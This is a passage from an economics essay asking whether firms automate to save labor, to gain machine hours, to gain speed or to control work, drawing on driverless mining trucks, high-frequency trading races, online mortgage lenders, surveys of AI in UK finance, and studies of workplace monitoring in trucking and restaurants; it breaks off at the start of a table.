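*Simulating the Economics of Autonomous Haulage for Mining Trucks* (Malykhanov and Vosloo, 2024) tests the two views more directly because it varies the size of the truck. It reports 924 simulation experiments with different numbers of trucks and excavators at three pit depths, run to find the fleets that met the output target with the least queuing. The study used the results to calculate the mine's net present value, all its future profits converted into today's money. International Mining's *Pronto and Whittle study says bigger not better for autonomous mining trucks* reports that the model was a typical copper mine with an 18-year life. Downtime and delays took up 20% of available time for trucks with drivers and 5% for driverless trucks, so a driverless truck worked about 19% more hours than one with a driver.

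The baseline was a mine using 100-ton trucks with drivers. Making those trucks driverless raised the mine's value by 23%. Compared with the same baseline, switching to 40-ton trucks lowered the value by 9% with drivers and raised it by 31% without them. Automating the 40-ton trucks therefore raised the mine's value by 44%, from 91% of the baseline to 131%.

In the simulation, automation brought a larger gain on small trucks than on larger, more expensive ones, the opposite of what one would expect if machine hours were the main source of value. A small truck costs less to buy but still needs a driver, so a mine that uses small trucks employs more than twice as many drivers for the same load. Malykhanov and Vosloo attribute the small trucks' poor results with drivers to higher labor costs and congestion. The result supports the labor view but doesn't prove it, because automation also made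 the small trucks faster and reduced congestion, and Malykhanov and Vosloo don't separate these effects from the savings on drivers.

Pronto AI, which sells driverless systems, asked for the study, and the result suits its business. InvestMETS's *No swarming yet in trillion-dollar market* notes that Pronto serves mines with small fleets or smaller trucks and that the comparison leaves out the giant trucks used in the biggest mines. An idle hour costs the most on those trucks, so the study could not test the case for machine hours where it is strongest.

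### Where mines have adopted driverless trucks

Komatsu, a Japanese equipment maker, sold the first commercial system for driverless mining trucks in 2008, and Australia soon became the main market. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite a count of 1,070 driverless trucks worldwide in 2022, of which 706 were in Australia. Both explanations predict Australia's large share, because its iron ore mines combine very large trucks with drivers who often have to fly in and live on site.

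China then overtook Australia as the country with the most autonomous haul trucks. The data company GlobalData counted 2,080 of these trucks worldwide in July 2024 and 3,832 a year later, according to the trade publication Mining Technology. China went from 562 to 2,090, while Australia went from 927 to 1,024. Canada had 344 and Chile 208. The count needs some care because it includes trucks that are only "autonomous-ready", according to GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector* (2025).

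Growth in China has continued since. Suppliers there had shipped nearly 8,500 driverless systems for mine trucks by the end of June 2026 and expected to pass 10,000 by the end of the year, according to 中金在线's *无人驾驶矿卡加快规模化落地* (2026), which the financial site republished from the state newspaper *Economic Daily*. The largest supplier, Eacon, had more than 3,100 trucks running and over 1,000 on order. Another Chinese supplier, CiDi, reports shipping 1,900 trucks, according to Gonzalez's *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (2026). Shipment totals count every system ever sold, so they overstate the number in use.

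GlobalData's count for 2025 may have been too low, however. Tiger Brokers' *Leading Autonomous Mining Vehicle Firm EACON Nears Hong Kong IPO* puts Eacon's active fleet at 2,580 at the end of 2025, more than GlobalData had found in the whole country five months earlier.

Outside China, driverless trucks are fewer but often much bigger. Komatsu put its 1,000th driverless truck of the largest class to work at a gold mine in Nevada, according to *Komatsu becomes first OEM to commission 1,000 ultra-class autonomous haul trucks*. Caterpillar had sold about 700 systems when Bamboo Works published *With BYD backing, autonomous EV mining truck maker Boonray drives toward IPO*. At Roy Hill, an Australian iron ore mine, a fleet of 78 converted trucks has moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

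Most mines still employ drivers. After about 20 years, only a low single-digit percentage of the world's mining equipment runs by itself, according to InvestMETS's *EACON debut signals mining autonomy shift*. Adoption would probably have gone further if the extra machine hours were worth as much in every mine as in one that is short of trucks.

### Why China

Chinese mines now buy most of the driverless trucks, although they pay drivers less than Australian mines do. This is a puzzle if firms buy the trucks mainly to save labor. According to Mining Technology, the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia used to need about 300 trucks and 1,200 drivers to run day and night, or four drivers per truck. If a driver there costs $20,000 a year (an assumption) and a driverless truck needs 0.8 people, the labor saving is $64,000 per truck a year, about a ninth of the saving in the Australian example.

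The Yimin mine began trials in 2020 with converted diesel trucks that could carry 172 tonnes. By 2024, its driverless trucks were 20% more productive than trucks with drivers. In May 2025, the mine put 100 battery-electric trucks without cabs into service. They work at temperatures as low as −48.5°C, and automated stations change their batteries in about five minutes. If the new trucks match the 20% productivity gain and each conventional truck needs four drivers, the fleet would replace 120 conventional trucks and 480 drivers.

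Shengli East No. 2, another mine in Inner Mongolia, suggests that firms don't always adopt driverless trucks for extra output. It runs 260 driverless electric trucks, and a member of its project staff told *Economic Daily* that they are about as efficient as trucks with drivers. He may have meant output per hour, in which case the trucks could still produce more by working longer. But the 20% gain at Yimin does not apply everywhere, and the company kept expanding automation anyway.

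Driver shortages are one explanation. A manager at CiDi told the newspaper that mine haulage is dangerous, heavy work and that hiring for it is increasingly difficult. CiDi sells driverless technology, so this is weak evidence, but it matches what Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard from mining companies in other countries. A shortage supports the labor view and fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that aging countries adopt more robots.

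State policy may also drive adoption. *China to accelerate AI, robot use in high-risk coal mines* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the coal industry plan announced in August 2026 calls for "intelligent" mines to provide 75% of capacity by 2030 and for robots to take over hazardous posts. The largest driverless fleet, with 509 trucks in 2025, belongs to the state-owned China Energy, and a state-owned company may automate to meet a target even when the adoption rule is not met. The new plan came too late to explain the jump in 2024 and 2025, but its 75% target raises an existing share and so continues an older push. Policy also works through inspections. A GlobalData analyst quoted in Mining Technology says that in the second half of 2025 Inner Mongolia suspended 15 mines and Shanxi province halted or cut back 54 for safety reasons. A mine that fears closure has a reason to take people out of the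 pit, whatever their wages.

Electric trucks are a third, newer explanation. Edstrom (2026), in *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar*, reports that Eacon's system now runs on more than 1,500 battery-electric trucks. Electricity can be much cheaper than diesel, and the software that dispatches driverless trucks can also decide when each one changes its battery. A mine that adopts electric trucks and automation together may credit the whole saving to automation. But GlobalData had found only 278 battery-powered mine trucks in China in March 2025, and the country had more than 2,000 driverless ones that July. Most of the early growth must therefore have been in fuel-burning trucks, so electric trucks can explain only the later growth.

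The price may also be artificially low. Eacon made a net loss of 390 million yuan in 2024 on revenue of 986 million, according to Caixin Global (2025). That is roughly $55,000 for each of the 1,000 or so trucks it had running at the end of the year. Part of the loss may reflect research or accounting charges, but gross profit was also only 7.5% of revenue. When investors cover some of the cost, even a small labor saving can be enough to justify switching, so adoption in China may slow if suppliers raise their prices.

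Together, these explanations make the labor view more plausible than wages alone suggest. They also make China weak evidence that machine hours decide adoption. Its mines would probably buy driverless trucks even if the trucks worked no more hours than trucks with drivers, as apparently happens at Shengli East No. 2.

### What happened to the drivers

Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited 10 mines in Australia, Chile, Sweden and the United States and interviewed staff and equipment suppliers. Companies generally reported no redundancies from automation, although one might expect layoffs if the aim were to cut labor. They needed fewer equipment operators but more specialists in software, sensors and electrical work, and they linked the productivity gains to running the machines for longer.

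This evidence for machine hours is weaker than it looks. The companies were describing their own conduct to visitors, and all of them had chosen to let the researchers in. A mine can also save labor without dismissing anyone. When Rio Tinto expanded its driverless fleet, it promised its workers new roles and retraining, and in the same announcement said it expected the trucks to contribute to a $5 billion productivity program.

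One Chilean mine interviewed more than 200 employees for jobs with its new system and transferred 80. Haight and Burgess-Limerick don't report what became of the rest. If they all stayed at the mine in other jobs it needed to fill, it still avoided hiring the same number of people from outside.

Control rooms also bring new labor costs. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe controllers who work past their 12-hour shifts and go as long as six hours without a break. Mines struggle to recruit and keep controllers, and each departure adds to the workload of those who remain. The published figure of 0.8 people per truck may therefore reflect staffing that mines can't sustain. But moving control rooms to cities saves money on flights and lodging and lets companies hire people who would never live at a mine. Evans (2026), in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*,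 reports that Australian mines are still redefining jobs and retraining workers.

### How far mining separates the two explanations

A driverless truck saves both the driver's salary and the working time lost to lunch breaks, so a mine's results can't show which of the two its managers wanted. Cases where only one kind of gain is possible are more useful for finding out why firms adopt.

In 2024, Caterpillar automated four 100-ton trucks at the Luck Stone quarry in Chantilly, Virginia. The trucks work a single shift, according to Caterpillar's *Cat® Autonomy Solutions*, so the quarry had little use for round-the-clock operation. If it had bought the system at full price, it would be good evidence against the machine-hours explanation. But Caterpillar wanted a first quarry customer and placed its own team on the site, so the deal may not show what an ordinary quarry would pay for. Heidelberg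 Materials, a maker of cement and crushed stone, will provide a larger test, having agreed to put Pronto's system on more than 100 trucks within three years.

Chinese coal mining offers a second test. When safety inspections limit how much a mine may dig, extra truck hours have little value. Yet Eacon's active trucks increased from about 1,000 at the end of 2024 to 2,580 a year later, while inspectors were restricting output in the main coal regions. The mines that bought trucks may not be the ones inspectors restricted, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

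The best evidence that machine hours drive adoption still comes from the Pilbara, where a few companies run very large trucks and reported higher output per truck early on. I would guess that the extra hours at those mines were worth at least as much as the savings on drivers whenever iron ore prices were high. Elsewhere, the evidence points more toward labor, and state policy is important in China. If machine hours decide adoption, a mine's ore margins and spare processing capacity should predict it, whereas if labor does, the number of drivers per tonne should. Mining companies have the data to check this, but they mostly publish fleet-wide averages.

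## The case that speed decides: trading and lending

A mining truck that works 10% longer hauls about 10% more rock, but in some businesses a small improvement brings a much larger gain because whoever acts first takes everything. If two trading programs spot the same bargain, the faster one gets the whole profit, even if it is only a millionth of a second ahead and the slower one runs on cheaper computers. Firms in such businesses will pay a lot for a tiny gain in speed, whether or not the new equipment replaces any workers.

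### The race to hit a stale quote

In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell in reaction to market news within thousandths or millionths of a second. Budish, Cramton and Shim argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that the way exchanges handle orders makes firms waste money on speed.

A market maker is a firm that offers both to buy and to sell at any moment. If shares of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, trade at about $100, a market maker might offer to buy them at $99.99 and sell them at $100.01. These offers are its quotes, and it makes money from the 2-cent gap between them, called the spread.

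Now the price of S&P 500 futures, which are contracts on the same index, jumps in Chicago, and the fund's shares are worth $100.10. The offer to sell at $100.01 is now a stale quote, and anyone who accepts it gains 9 cents a share, or $900 on 10,000 shares. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer while its rivals send orders to buy at the old price, which traders call sniping. Every firm saw the same news, but the exchange processes messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so only the first one succeeds.

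Suppose that five equally fast firms compete and that this happens ten times a day, so that $9,000 a day is at stake. Each firm gets there first a fifth of the time. A firm that only snipes collects $1,800 a day. The market maker cancels in time on a fifth of the occasions and loses $7,200 a day on the rest. It will go on quoting only if that pays at least as well as sniping, so it has to earn $9,000 a day from the spread. Ordinary investors therefore pay the whole prize through a wider spread. (The example ignores the fact that a wider spread makes sniping a little less profitable.)

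The firms then spend the prize on speed. If fast equipment costs each firm $1,000 a day, new firms keep joining until nine of them share the $9,000 prize, which then only covers the cost of their equipment.

Faster equipment doesn't reduce the profit from being first. Budish and colleagues studied price gaps between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the index. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit on each one hardly changed. They valued trading on these gaps at about $75 million a year. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, cites a $300 million private cable as an example of what firms invest in speed. It opened in 2010 between Chicago and the New York area and cut a message's round trip by about three milliseconds.

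### Why both firms buy

Suppose two firms, A and B, compete for $20 million a year of sniping profits. They are equally fast, so each wins half of the races. A faster link to the exchange costs $6 million a year, and if only one firm has it, that firm wins every race. The table shows each firm's yearly profit.

| | B keeps its old link | B buys the faster link |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its old link** | A: $10 million, B: $10 million | A: $0, B: $14 million |
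| **A buys the faster link** | A: $14 million, B: $0 | A: $4 million, B: $4 million |

If B keeps its old link, A earns $14 million by buying a new one and $10 million by not buying. If B buys, A earns $4 million by buying and nothing by not buying. A earns more by buying in either case, and so does B. Both firms buy, and each still wins half of the races but makes $4 million instead of $10 million. The company that sells the links collects $12 million.

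An agreement to stay slow would be hard to keep, because either firm could make an extra $4 million by breaking it. Even if both kept it, a third firm could buy the link and win every race. If an even faster link later becomes available for another $3 million a year, both firms buy that too, and their profits fall to $1 million each. In the original table, both firms would refuse the link only if it cost more than $10 million, half of the prize.

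The labor saving L in the adoption rule is zero here. For a firm whose rival has already bought a link, G is $10 million and C is $6 million, so the private return is $4 million a year. The firm's winnings come entirely from the rival, so each link produces a social loss of $6 million a year.

### Races on the London exchange

Ordinary market data show the orders that changed an exchange's list of offers. They leave out the orders that arrived too late, so researchers could not see who had lost a race or even that there had been one. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) fills this gap with the messages that firms and the London Stock Exchange send each other. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, used its legal powers to obtain them. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages and cover the shares of the 350 largest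 listed companies over 43 trading days in the late summer and autumn of 2015.

When a firm tries to snipe or cancel too late, the exchange tells it the attempt failed. Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants went for the same shares at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

Each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next participant by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Margins were so small that in about 4% of races, random delays inside the exchange's computers made the message that arrived first lose. Races made up about 22% of trading volume, or 44% with the widest window the researchers tried, which counted messages up to three thousandths of a second apart as simultaneous.

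The average race was worth only about £2, and six firms won 82% of races. In races, these six mostly accepted other firms' offers, and participants outside the group supplied more than half of all the accepted offers.

Aquilina and colleagues estimated the cost to other investors by dividing the profits from races by the value of all trading outside races. They got 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or £53 on £1 million of shares. Investors paid just over 3 basis points in total to trade, so ending the races would cut that cost by about 17%. The races cost a household about 50 pence when it buys £10,000 of shares, and a fund that trades £10 billion a year about £530,000.

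Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total at about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The global figure assumes that races elsewhere yield similar winnings for a given amount of trading and price movement. It measures those winnings, not what firms spend on speed. Because so few firms win most of the races, they may keep a good part of the winnings as profit.

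These races are the clearest case so far of adoption that has nothing to do with wages. People need about a fifth of a second to react to something they see, at least 20,000 times the usual winning margin, so a human trader would lose every race even if they worked for free. The firms' old equipment was already automatic, so replacing it saved no traders' pay. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that the firms' most important investment in the race may be highly skilled people, so the race probably raises labor costs.

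### Did faster trading help investors?

Defenders of fast trading reply that it made markets cheaper and prices more accurate. A market maker that can cancel quickly loses less to snipers, so it can offer a narrower spread. Jones (2013), in *What do we know about high-frequency trading?*, notes that trading costs fell steadily over the decade in which high-frequency trading grew, but warns that this does not prove one caused the other.

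*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) provides better causal evidence. In 2003, the New York Stock Exchange began to update its quotes automatically, a few stocks at a time, which made it easier to trade those stocks by computer. Spreads on large companies' stocks then narrowed, and their quotes reflected news more quickly.

Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic trading has on the whole lowered the cost of trading, but they add that most of the fall came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when computers were replacing people on trading floors. Competition over microseconds came later. Replacing floor traders with computers probably had a large social return, and it also saved labor. It is much harder to see who gains when a computer that reacts in 10 microseconds replaces one that reacts in 20.

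To end the race for speed, Budish and colleagues want exchanges to collect orders and match them at a single price, for example every tenth of a second. Computers would still do the trading, but a firm that is 5 microseconds faster would gain from it only when news arrived in the last 5 microseconds before an auction, or 0.005% of the time. If the news came earlier, the market maker would have time to cancel its stale quote. If it didn't cancel, the snipers would have to outbid each other, and the profit would go to the market maker instead of to the fastest buyer.

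If they are right, an exchange could remove most of the reason to buy faster equipment by changing its rules, without any change in wages or in what the equipment can do.

### Faster mortgages

Borrowers care how long a lender takes to answer because, while they wait, the seller of a house may accept another offer or a promised interest rate may expire. Still, a lender doesn't win every customer by answering a moment sooner.

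*The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2019) compares American mortgage lenders that have a fully online application process with other lenders. Between 2010 and 2016, the online lenders' share of new mortgages rose from about 2% to 8%. After adjusting for differences between borrowers, loans and places, the paper finds that they processed applications about 20% faster than other lenders, or roughly 10 days sooner.

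Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for online lenders' speed, even though lenders have little reason to slow down for the sake of safety. American lenders sell most of their mortgages soon after making them, and the government insures many of the riskier ones, so other people bear much of the cost when a borrower stops paying. In the adoption rule, this means the share s is small. Yet Fuster and colleagues found no increase in defaults. Among government-insured loans, online lenders' loans defaulted about 25% less often than similar loans from other lenders. This doesn't show that software judges borrowers better, because people who choose to apply online may be more reliable in ways the data don't record.

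Part of the apparent benefit of speed is a labor saving. Loan applications surge when interest rates fall, and a lender that relies on clerks has to hire and train more of them or let applications pile up. Fuster and colleagues estimate that when applications double, processing takes 13.5 days longer at traditional lenders but only 7.5 days longer at online ones. An online lender can take on the extra business with fewer new staff, and its customers get an answer sooner. We can't tell from processing times alone which benefit led the lender to invest.

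Loan prices offer a little evidence that speed matters. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, found that online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more interest than comparable non-bank lenders, or about $450 a year on a $300,000 mortgage. Borrowers seem to have paid extra for convenience, which includes speed. If the software's main benefit were cheaper processing, online lenders would probably have charged less than their rivals.

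### Lighter rules as a rival explanation

Online lenders also had a regulatory advantage unrelated to software. Most were shadow banks, which make loans but don't take deposits, so they were exempt from many bank rules. Moving an activity to a type of firm or a place with lighter rules is called regulatory arbitrage.

After the 2008 financial crisis, American banks had to hold more capital against possible losses, and they faced stricter supervision and expensive lawsuits over old mortgages. Shadow banks could make the same loans with fewer of these costs. Buchak and colleagues found that banks lent less in places where the burden on local banks had grown more, and that shadow banks filled part of the gap.

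Shadow banks' share of new mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Using a model of the mortgage market, Buchak and colleagues attribute about 60% of this growth to regulation and about 30% to technology. These estimates cover all shadow banks, including those that still used paper forms and loan officers. Those lenders grew too, so lighter rules were evidently enough to win business without new software.

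The split depends on a model that estimates the effect of technology from how online lenders grew relative to other shadow banks. Still, it is a reason to be careful about crediting a firm's success to its software, because a fast-growing lender that uses AI may have grown mostly because of rules that hold back its competitors. If regulators later applied those rules to it, many of its customers might go back to banks even though its software was just as fast.

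### What financial firms use AI for now

In the latest Bank of England and FCA survey of AI in British finance, published in October 2026, 86% of the 196 firms that answered used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators caution that the mix of firms and the questions changed between surveys. A broader government survey from early 2025 found that only 21% of firms in finance and real estate used AI, compared with 16% across the economy, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. Much of the difference between the two surveys probably comes from firm size, since large firms adopt AI far more often and the broader survey included many small ones.

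In the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms reported the most benefit from AI in data and analytical insights, fighting money laundering and fraud, and cybersecurity. Speed matters in stopping fraud even though banks aren't racing each other. A bank has a second or two to stop a fraudulent card payment before it goes through. It could never hire enough people to check every payment in that time, so without software most payments would go unchecked.

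The firms expected AI's benefits to grow most over the following three years in operational efficiency, productivity and their cost base. So even firms that did not yet see lower costs as AI's main benefit expected AI to cut their costs.

Financial firms are much more cautious about letting AI act by itself. An AI agent is a system that can carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. Among the 105 firms that completed the full 2026 survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support people's decisions. Agents could act within fixed rules at 46% of firms and had broad autonomy at 2%. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers within the next year. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relays a *Financial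 Times* report.

The trading industry pays millions to save microseconds, but the programs that win races follow simple rules, and some firms build them directly into computer chips. A large AI model is far too slow for sniping. It can help an analyst by summarizing a company's results in a minute instead of an hour, and a person can still approve the trade. A bad trade also costs the firm that makes it, so s is close to one here, and the firm has good reason to be careful.

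But some of the danger would fall on others. The same Chinese report describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs could end up manipulating prices without communicating, just by responding to each other's trades. A firm that profited from this would have little reason to stop it.

Third parties provided 39% of the AI systems that British financial firms reported in the 2026 survey, and 53% of those the firms considered most important. A firm that builds a faster system can stay ahead for a while, but a firm that rents one gains little if its rivals can rent the same product next month. It may still lose customers if it goes without. The payoff table then applies to office software as well, with the vendor in the place of the company that sells the links.

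### Labor savings in finance

Yu and Li (2026), in *From Clerks to Agentic AI*, found that automation had little visible effect on pay at five large American financial firms: Bank of America, BNY Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, S&P Global and State Street. They measured automation by how often each firm's annual filings used terms such as "machine learning" and "workflow automation", and compared each firm with itself over time. When a firm wrote more about AI, its labor expense per employee did not measurably change (estimated effect 0.0107, standard error 0.0219). Revenue per employee fell, while client money managed per employee rose.

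Yu and Li call their study exploratory, since it covers five firms and measures what they write about AI, which may differ from what they do with it. Its labor measure, expense per employee, is a bigger problem for anyone looking for labor savings, because it can stay the same or rise even when a firm saves a lot of labor. Suppose a bank employs 1,000 people at an average cost of $150,000 and uses AI to eliminate 100 jobs that cost $80,000 each. It saves $8 million a year, but its labor expense per employee rises to about $158,000 because the remaining employees cost more on average.

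The extra money managed per employee is more informative, because it may have let the firms hire fewer people. But the amount also rises when a firm's investments do well, and a sample of five is too small to separate the two effects.

Executives do expect AI to reduce employment in finance. In the American survey by Baslandze and colleagues, finance accounts for about 111,000 of the 502,000 job losses that the forecasts imply for 2026. That is 22% of the losses, though finance has only about 6% of American jobs, even including real estate. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 74,000 to 148,000, but even the low end is more than finance's share of jobs would suggest. Finance executives also expected some of the largest gains in revenue per worker, more than 2% in 2026.

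Most of the cuts would probably come outside trading. Finance executives expected the share of their staff in routine clerical work to fall by more than 2.5 percentage points by 2028. Baslandze and colleagues sorted written answers from all industries and found that executives described AI as replacing office and administrative work about twice as often as improving it. For accountants, financial analysts and similar jobs, executives mentioned improvement slightly more often than replacement. British financial firms also use AI most in operations and IT, the kind of department that employs many clerks, with about 31% of the systems they reported in 2026.

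## The case that firms automate to control work

A company can value a system that costs more than it saves in wages, and that neither keeps machines running longer nor speeds up customer service, because it lets managers see what employees do or decide how they do it. Critics of capitalism made this argument about factories and machine tools in the 1970s. Economists made a related argument by asking what employers lose when they don't know how hard people work.

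### Factories and machine tools

Before factories, merchants delivered wool and cotton to families who spun and wove them at home for piece rates. The families chose their own hours and could keep some of the material for themselves. In *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974), the economist Stephen Marglin argued that owners built factories mainly to end this independence. A factory owner could enforce longer hours and a steadier pace, so factories could outcompete home production without producing more per hour of effort.

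Adam Smith had argued that pin factories gave each worker a single step partly because this saved the time lost in changing tools. Marglin replied that one pin maker could save the same time by drawing wire for several days, then cutting all of it, then sharpening all the points. He argued that dividing the steps among workers also benefited the owner, because someone who only sharpens points has nothing to sell. *Knowledge and Power* (Marglin 1984) restated the thesis that the fine division of labor owed more to the control it gave capitalists than to any efficiency that the whole population shared.

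Some economic historians think Marglin's explanation misreads history. Water and steam engines had to drive many machines from one place, and those machines produced far more than a family could by hand. His explanation is most plausible for early factories that used the same hand tools as cottage workers.

Harry Braverman applied a similar argument to the twentieth century in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). According to the retrospective *Braverman and Labor and Monopoly Capital*, scholars widely regard the book as the founding text of labor process theory, the study of how employers organize and control work. He argued that managers use science and machinery to separate the planning of work from its execution. Engineers and office staff decide how to do a job, and the people who do it follow instructions and gradually lose their skill.

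Separating planning from execution can also save money. Suppose a metal part takes ten hours to make, and only two of them require a skilled machinist, who earns $40 an hour. If the machinist does everything, the part costs $400 in wages. If the machinist plans the work for two hours and someone on $20 an hour does the rest, it costs $240, because the firm no longer pays for skill it isn't using. The firm also depends less on the machinist, so it is hard to tell from the wage bill whether managers wanted cheaper labor or more control.

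Machine tools, which cut metal into parts, are the best-known test of this argument because engineers had two ways to automate them. Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* describes a method that General Electric invented in 1946 and 1947 in Schenectady, New York. The machine recorded the movements while a machinist made the first part by hand, and then repeated them. In the other method, numerical control, programmers turned a mathematical model of the part into cutting commands. The US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on it from 1949 to 1959. They assumed that programming would be trivial because they didn't realize how much of a machinist's skill was unwritten. The military spent $62 million on development alone, and the tools performed poorly and cost too much for small firms.

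Yet numerical control won out over machines that recorded a machinist's movements. In his 1984 book *Forces of Production*, Noble argued that technology does not develop by itself and that large companies, universities and the military shaped numerical control. Managers preferred a machine that took its instructions from the office, because recording left the skill, and some bargaining power, with workers on the shop floor.

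This is weak evidence about what firms will pay for control, because the Air Force paid for much of the development. Recording also had technical shortcomings. Kuttner and James Fallows both responded to the book in the *New York Review of Books*. Kuttner, who ran a tool company in Michigan, estimated that aerospace bureaucracies like those Noble had studied owned less than 10% of the installed machines. Most were in small workshops, where he thought they made workers more skilled. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired its history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably oppresses and deskills workers. If Kuttner was right, the same machine took planning away from machinists in large firms and gave it to them in small ones, so the machine didn't determine who had control.

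### What hidden effort costs a firm

Economists start from a firm that can't see how hard its employees work. An employee who takes it easy for a day gains some comfort but might lose the job. Taking it easy doesn't pay as long as

q × R ≥ e

- q is the probability that the firm notices and dismisses the employee.
- R is how much more the job is worth to the employee than the next-best one.
- e is the value to the employee of an easy day.

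Suppose an employee values a day of slacking at $20, the firm notices one such day in 50, and a dismissed employee loses a year of whatever the job pays above the alternative. The firm then has to pay at least $1,000 a year more than the alternative to keep people working, since 0.02 × $1,000 = $20. If a monitoring system lets it notice one in five, $100 is enough. With 100 employees, the firm can save $90,000 a year without dismissing anyone.

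Output doesn't change here, because employees worked hard before and still do. If the system costs $20,000 a year, the firm gains $70,000, the employees lose $90,000, and society as a whole loses the $20,000.

The same system can also raise output. Suppose the firm had paid nothing extra, so its employees took it easy every day, as they could in other jobs. Each easy day costs the firm $50 of output. After installing the system, the firm must pay employees $20 more a day for the harder work or they will leave, plus the $100 a year that keeps them from slacking. Over 250 working days, each employee produces $12,500 more and earns $5,100 more. The firm gains $720,000 a year after paying for the system, and its employees are slightly better off.

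In *The Demand for Monitoring Technologies*, Hubbard (2000) predicted from his study of trucking that networked devices would raise both productivity and pay in many jobs where workers' performance is hard to evaluate.

Profit rises in both examples, so researchers can't tell from profit alone whether a system raised output. To distinguish the two cases, they need to measure workers' output, their pay and how much harder they worked, but they rarely have all three measures.

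### Computers in American trucks

In the late 1980s, American trucking companies began installing two kinds of on-board computer. Trip recorders logged when the engine ran, how fast the truck went, how hard it accelerated and braked, and how much fuel it used, but the company could read the data only when the truck returned. In 1992, a recorder cost about $500. Electronic vehicle management systems, which cost $3,000 to $4,000, recorded the same data, reported the truck's location almost immediately, and let dispatchers and drivers exchange messages. Companies bought both devices by choice, whereas American law later required driving-hours recorders.

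Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, asked whether the devices changed who owned the trucks. A driver who owns the truck has a reason to look after it. A company driver may prefer to take longer breaks and drive fast, which wears out the truck and wastes fuel. But a driver-owner can refuse a load, and if the truck is far from home, the company has little choice but to negotiate. If a recorder shows the company how its employees drive, the company has less reason to use driver-owners.

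Baker and Hubbard used census surveys of about 19,000 trucks in 1987 and 35,000 in 1992. Almost no truck had an on-board computer in 1987, but about a fifth did in 1992. Meanwhile, the share of trucks driven by their owners fell from 14.6% to 10.1% overall, and from 21.1% to 13.9% among trucks that usually worked more than 200 miles from base. Baker and Hubbard grouped trucks by state, cargo, trailer and distance, and found that driver ownership fell most in the groups that adopted the most computers. They attribute between a quarter and a half of the decline to the computers.

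The result depends somewhat on the method. When they used a simpler statistical model and included every group, the estimated effect was small and could have been zero. They point out that nearly half of the groups had no driver-owners in either year, so the share of driver-owners could not have fallen in those groups.

Some evidence also suggests that employees drove more carefully with trip recorders. Long-distance trucks with recorders got more miles per gallon, and the advantage was about 0.16 miles per gallon larger for company drivers than for driver-owners. Driver-owners already had a strong reason to save fuel, so the difference roughly measures the effect of supervision. At the fuel price of the time, it saved $620 a year on a truck that covered 100,000 miles, more than the price of the recorder. The estimate is only weakly significant because very few driver-owners had recorders.

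Hubbard then found, in *Information, Decisions, and Productivity*, that trucks with the advanced systems covered 12.7% more miles with cargo in 1997 than trucks without a computer, after adjusting for how often each truck was in use. That is about 8,200 more miles a year, or five fewer idle or empty hours in a 40-hour week. Trucks with only a trip recorder covered 2.3% more, though the true difference could easily be zero. Three-quarters of the benefit went to trucks that hauled goods long distances in ordinary trailers, where finding a return load matters most.

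Companies that were already good at filling trucks may have bought more of the advanced systems. Hubbard doubts that this explains the result, because early adopters would then have shown an advantage in 1992, and he found none. He thinks companies needed time to learn how to use the systems.

Most of the extra output therefore came from telling dispatchers where the trucks were rather than from making drivers work harder. Companies' purchases are consistent with this. Between 1992 and 1997, the share of trucks with trip recorders rose from 7.8% to 8.4%, while the share with advanced systems rose from 11.1% to 24.9%. If companies had mainly wanted to discipline drivers, most could have bought trip recorders, which cost a fraction as much.

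On-board computers in trucks changed who controlled the work. Baker and Hubbard (2002), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, found that the features for supervising drivers led manufacturers and shops to carry more goods in their own trucks, whereas the dispatching features led them to hire trucking companies. The surveys didn't cover drivers' pay, so they can't show whether drivers shared in the gain. Society benefits from saved fuel and fewer empty miles, but some drivers lost the freedom to choose their own speed, breaks or loads.

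### Theft reports in restaurants

In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied Restaurant Guard, a program that left managers with the same staff and equipment. It searched sales records for signs of theft by waiters and bartenders. A waiter might take cash for a drink, cancel the drink in the computer and keep the money. Each week, the program gave managers a list of the cases that were too obvious to deny. The data covered about two years at 392 restaurants that adopted the program, from five chains across 38 American states.

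The restaurants got the program at different times, depending on where the vendor's installation team was that week, so those with the most theft were unlikely to have gone first. Pierce and colleagues could therefore compare changes at each restaurant after installation with changes at restaurants still waiting for the program.

| Weekly change per restaurant | Amount | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
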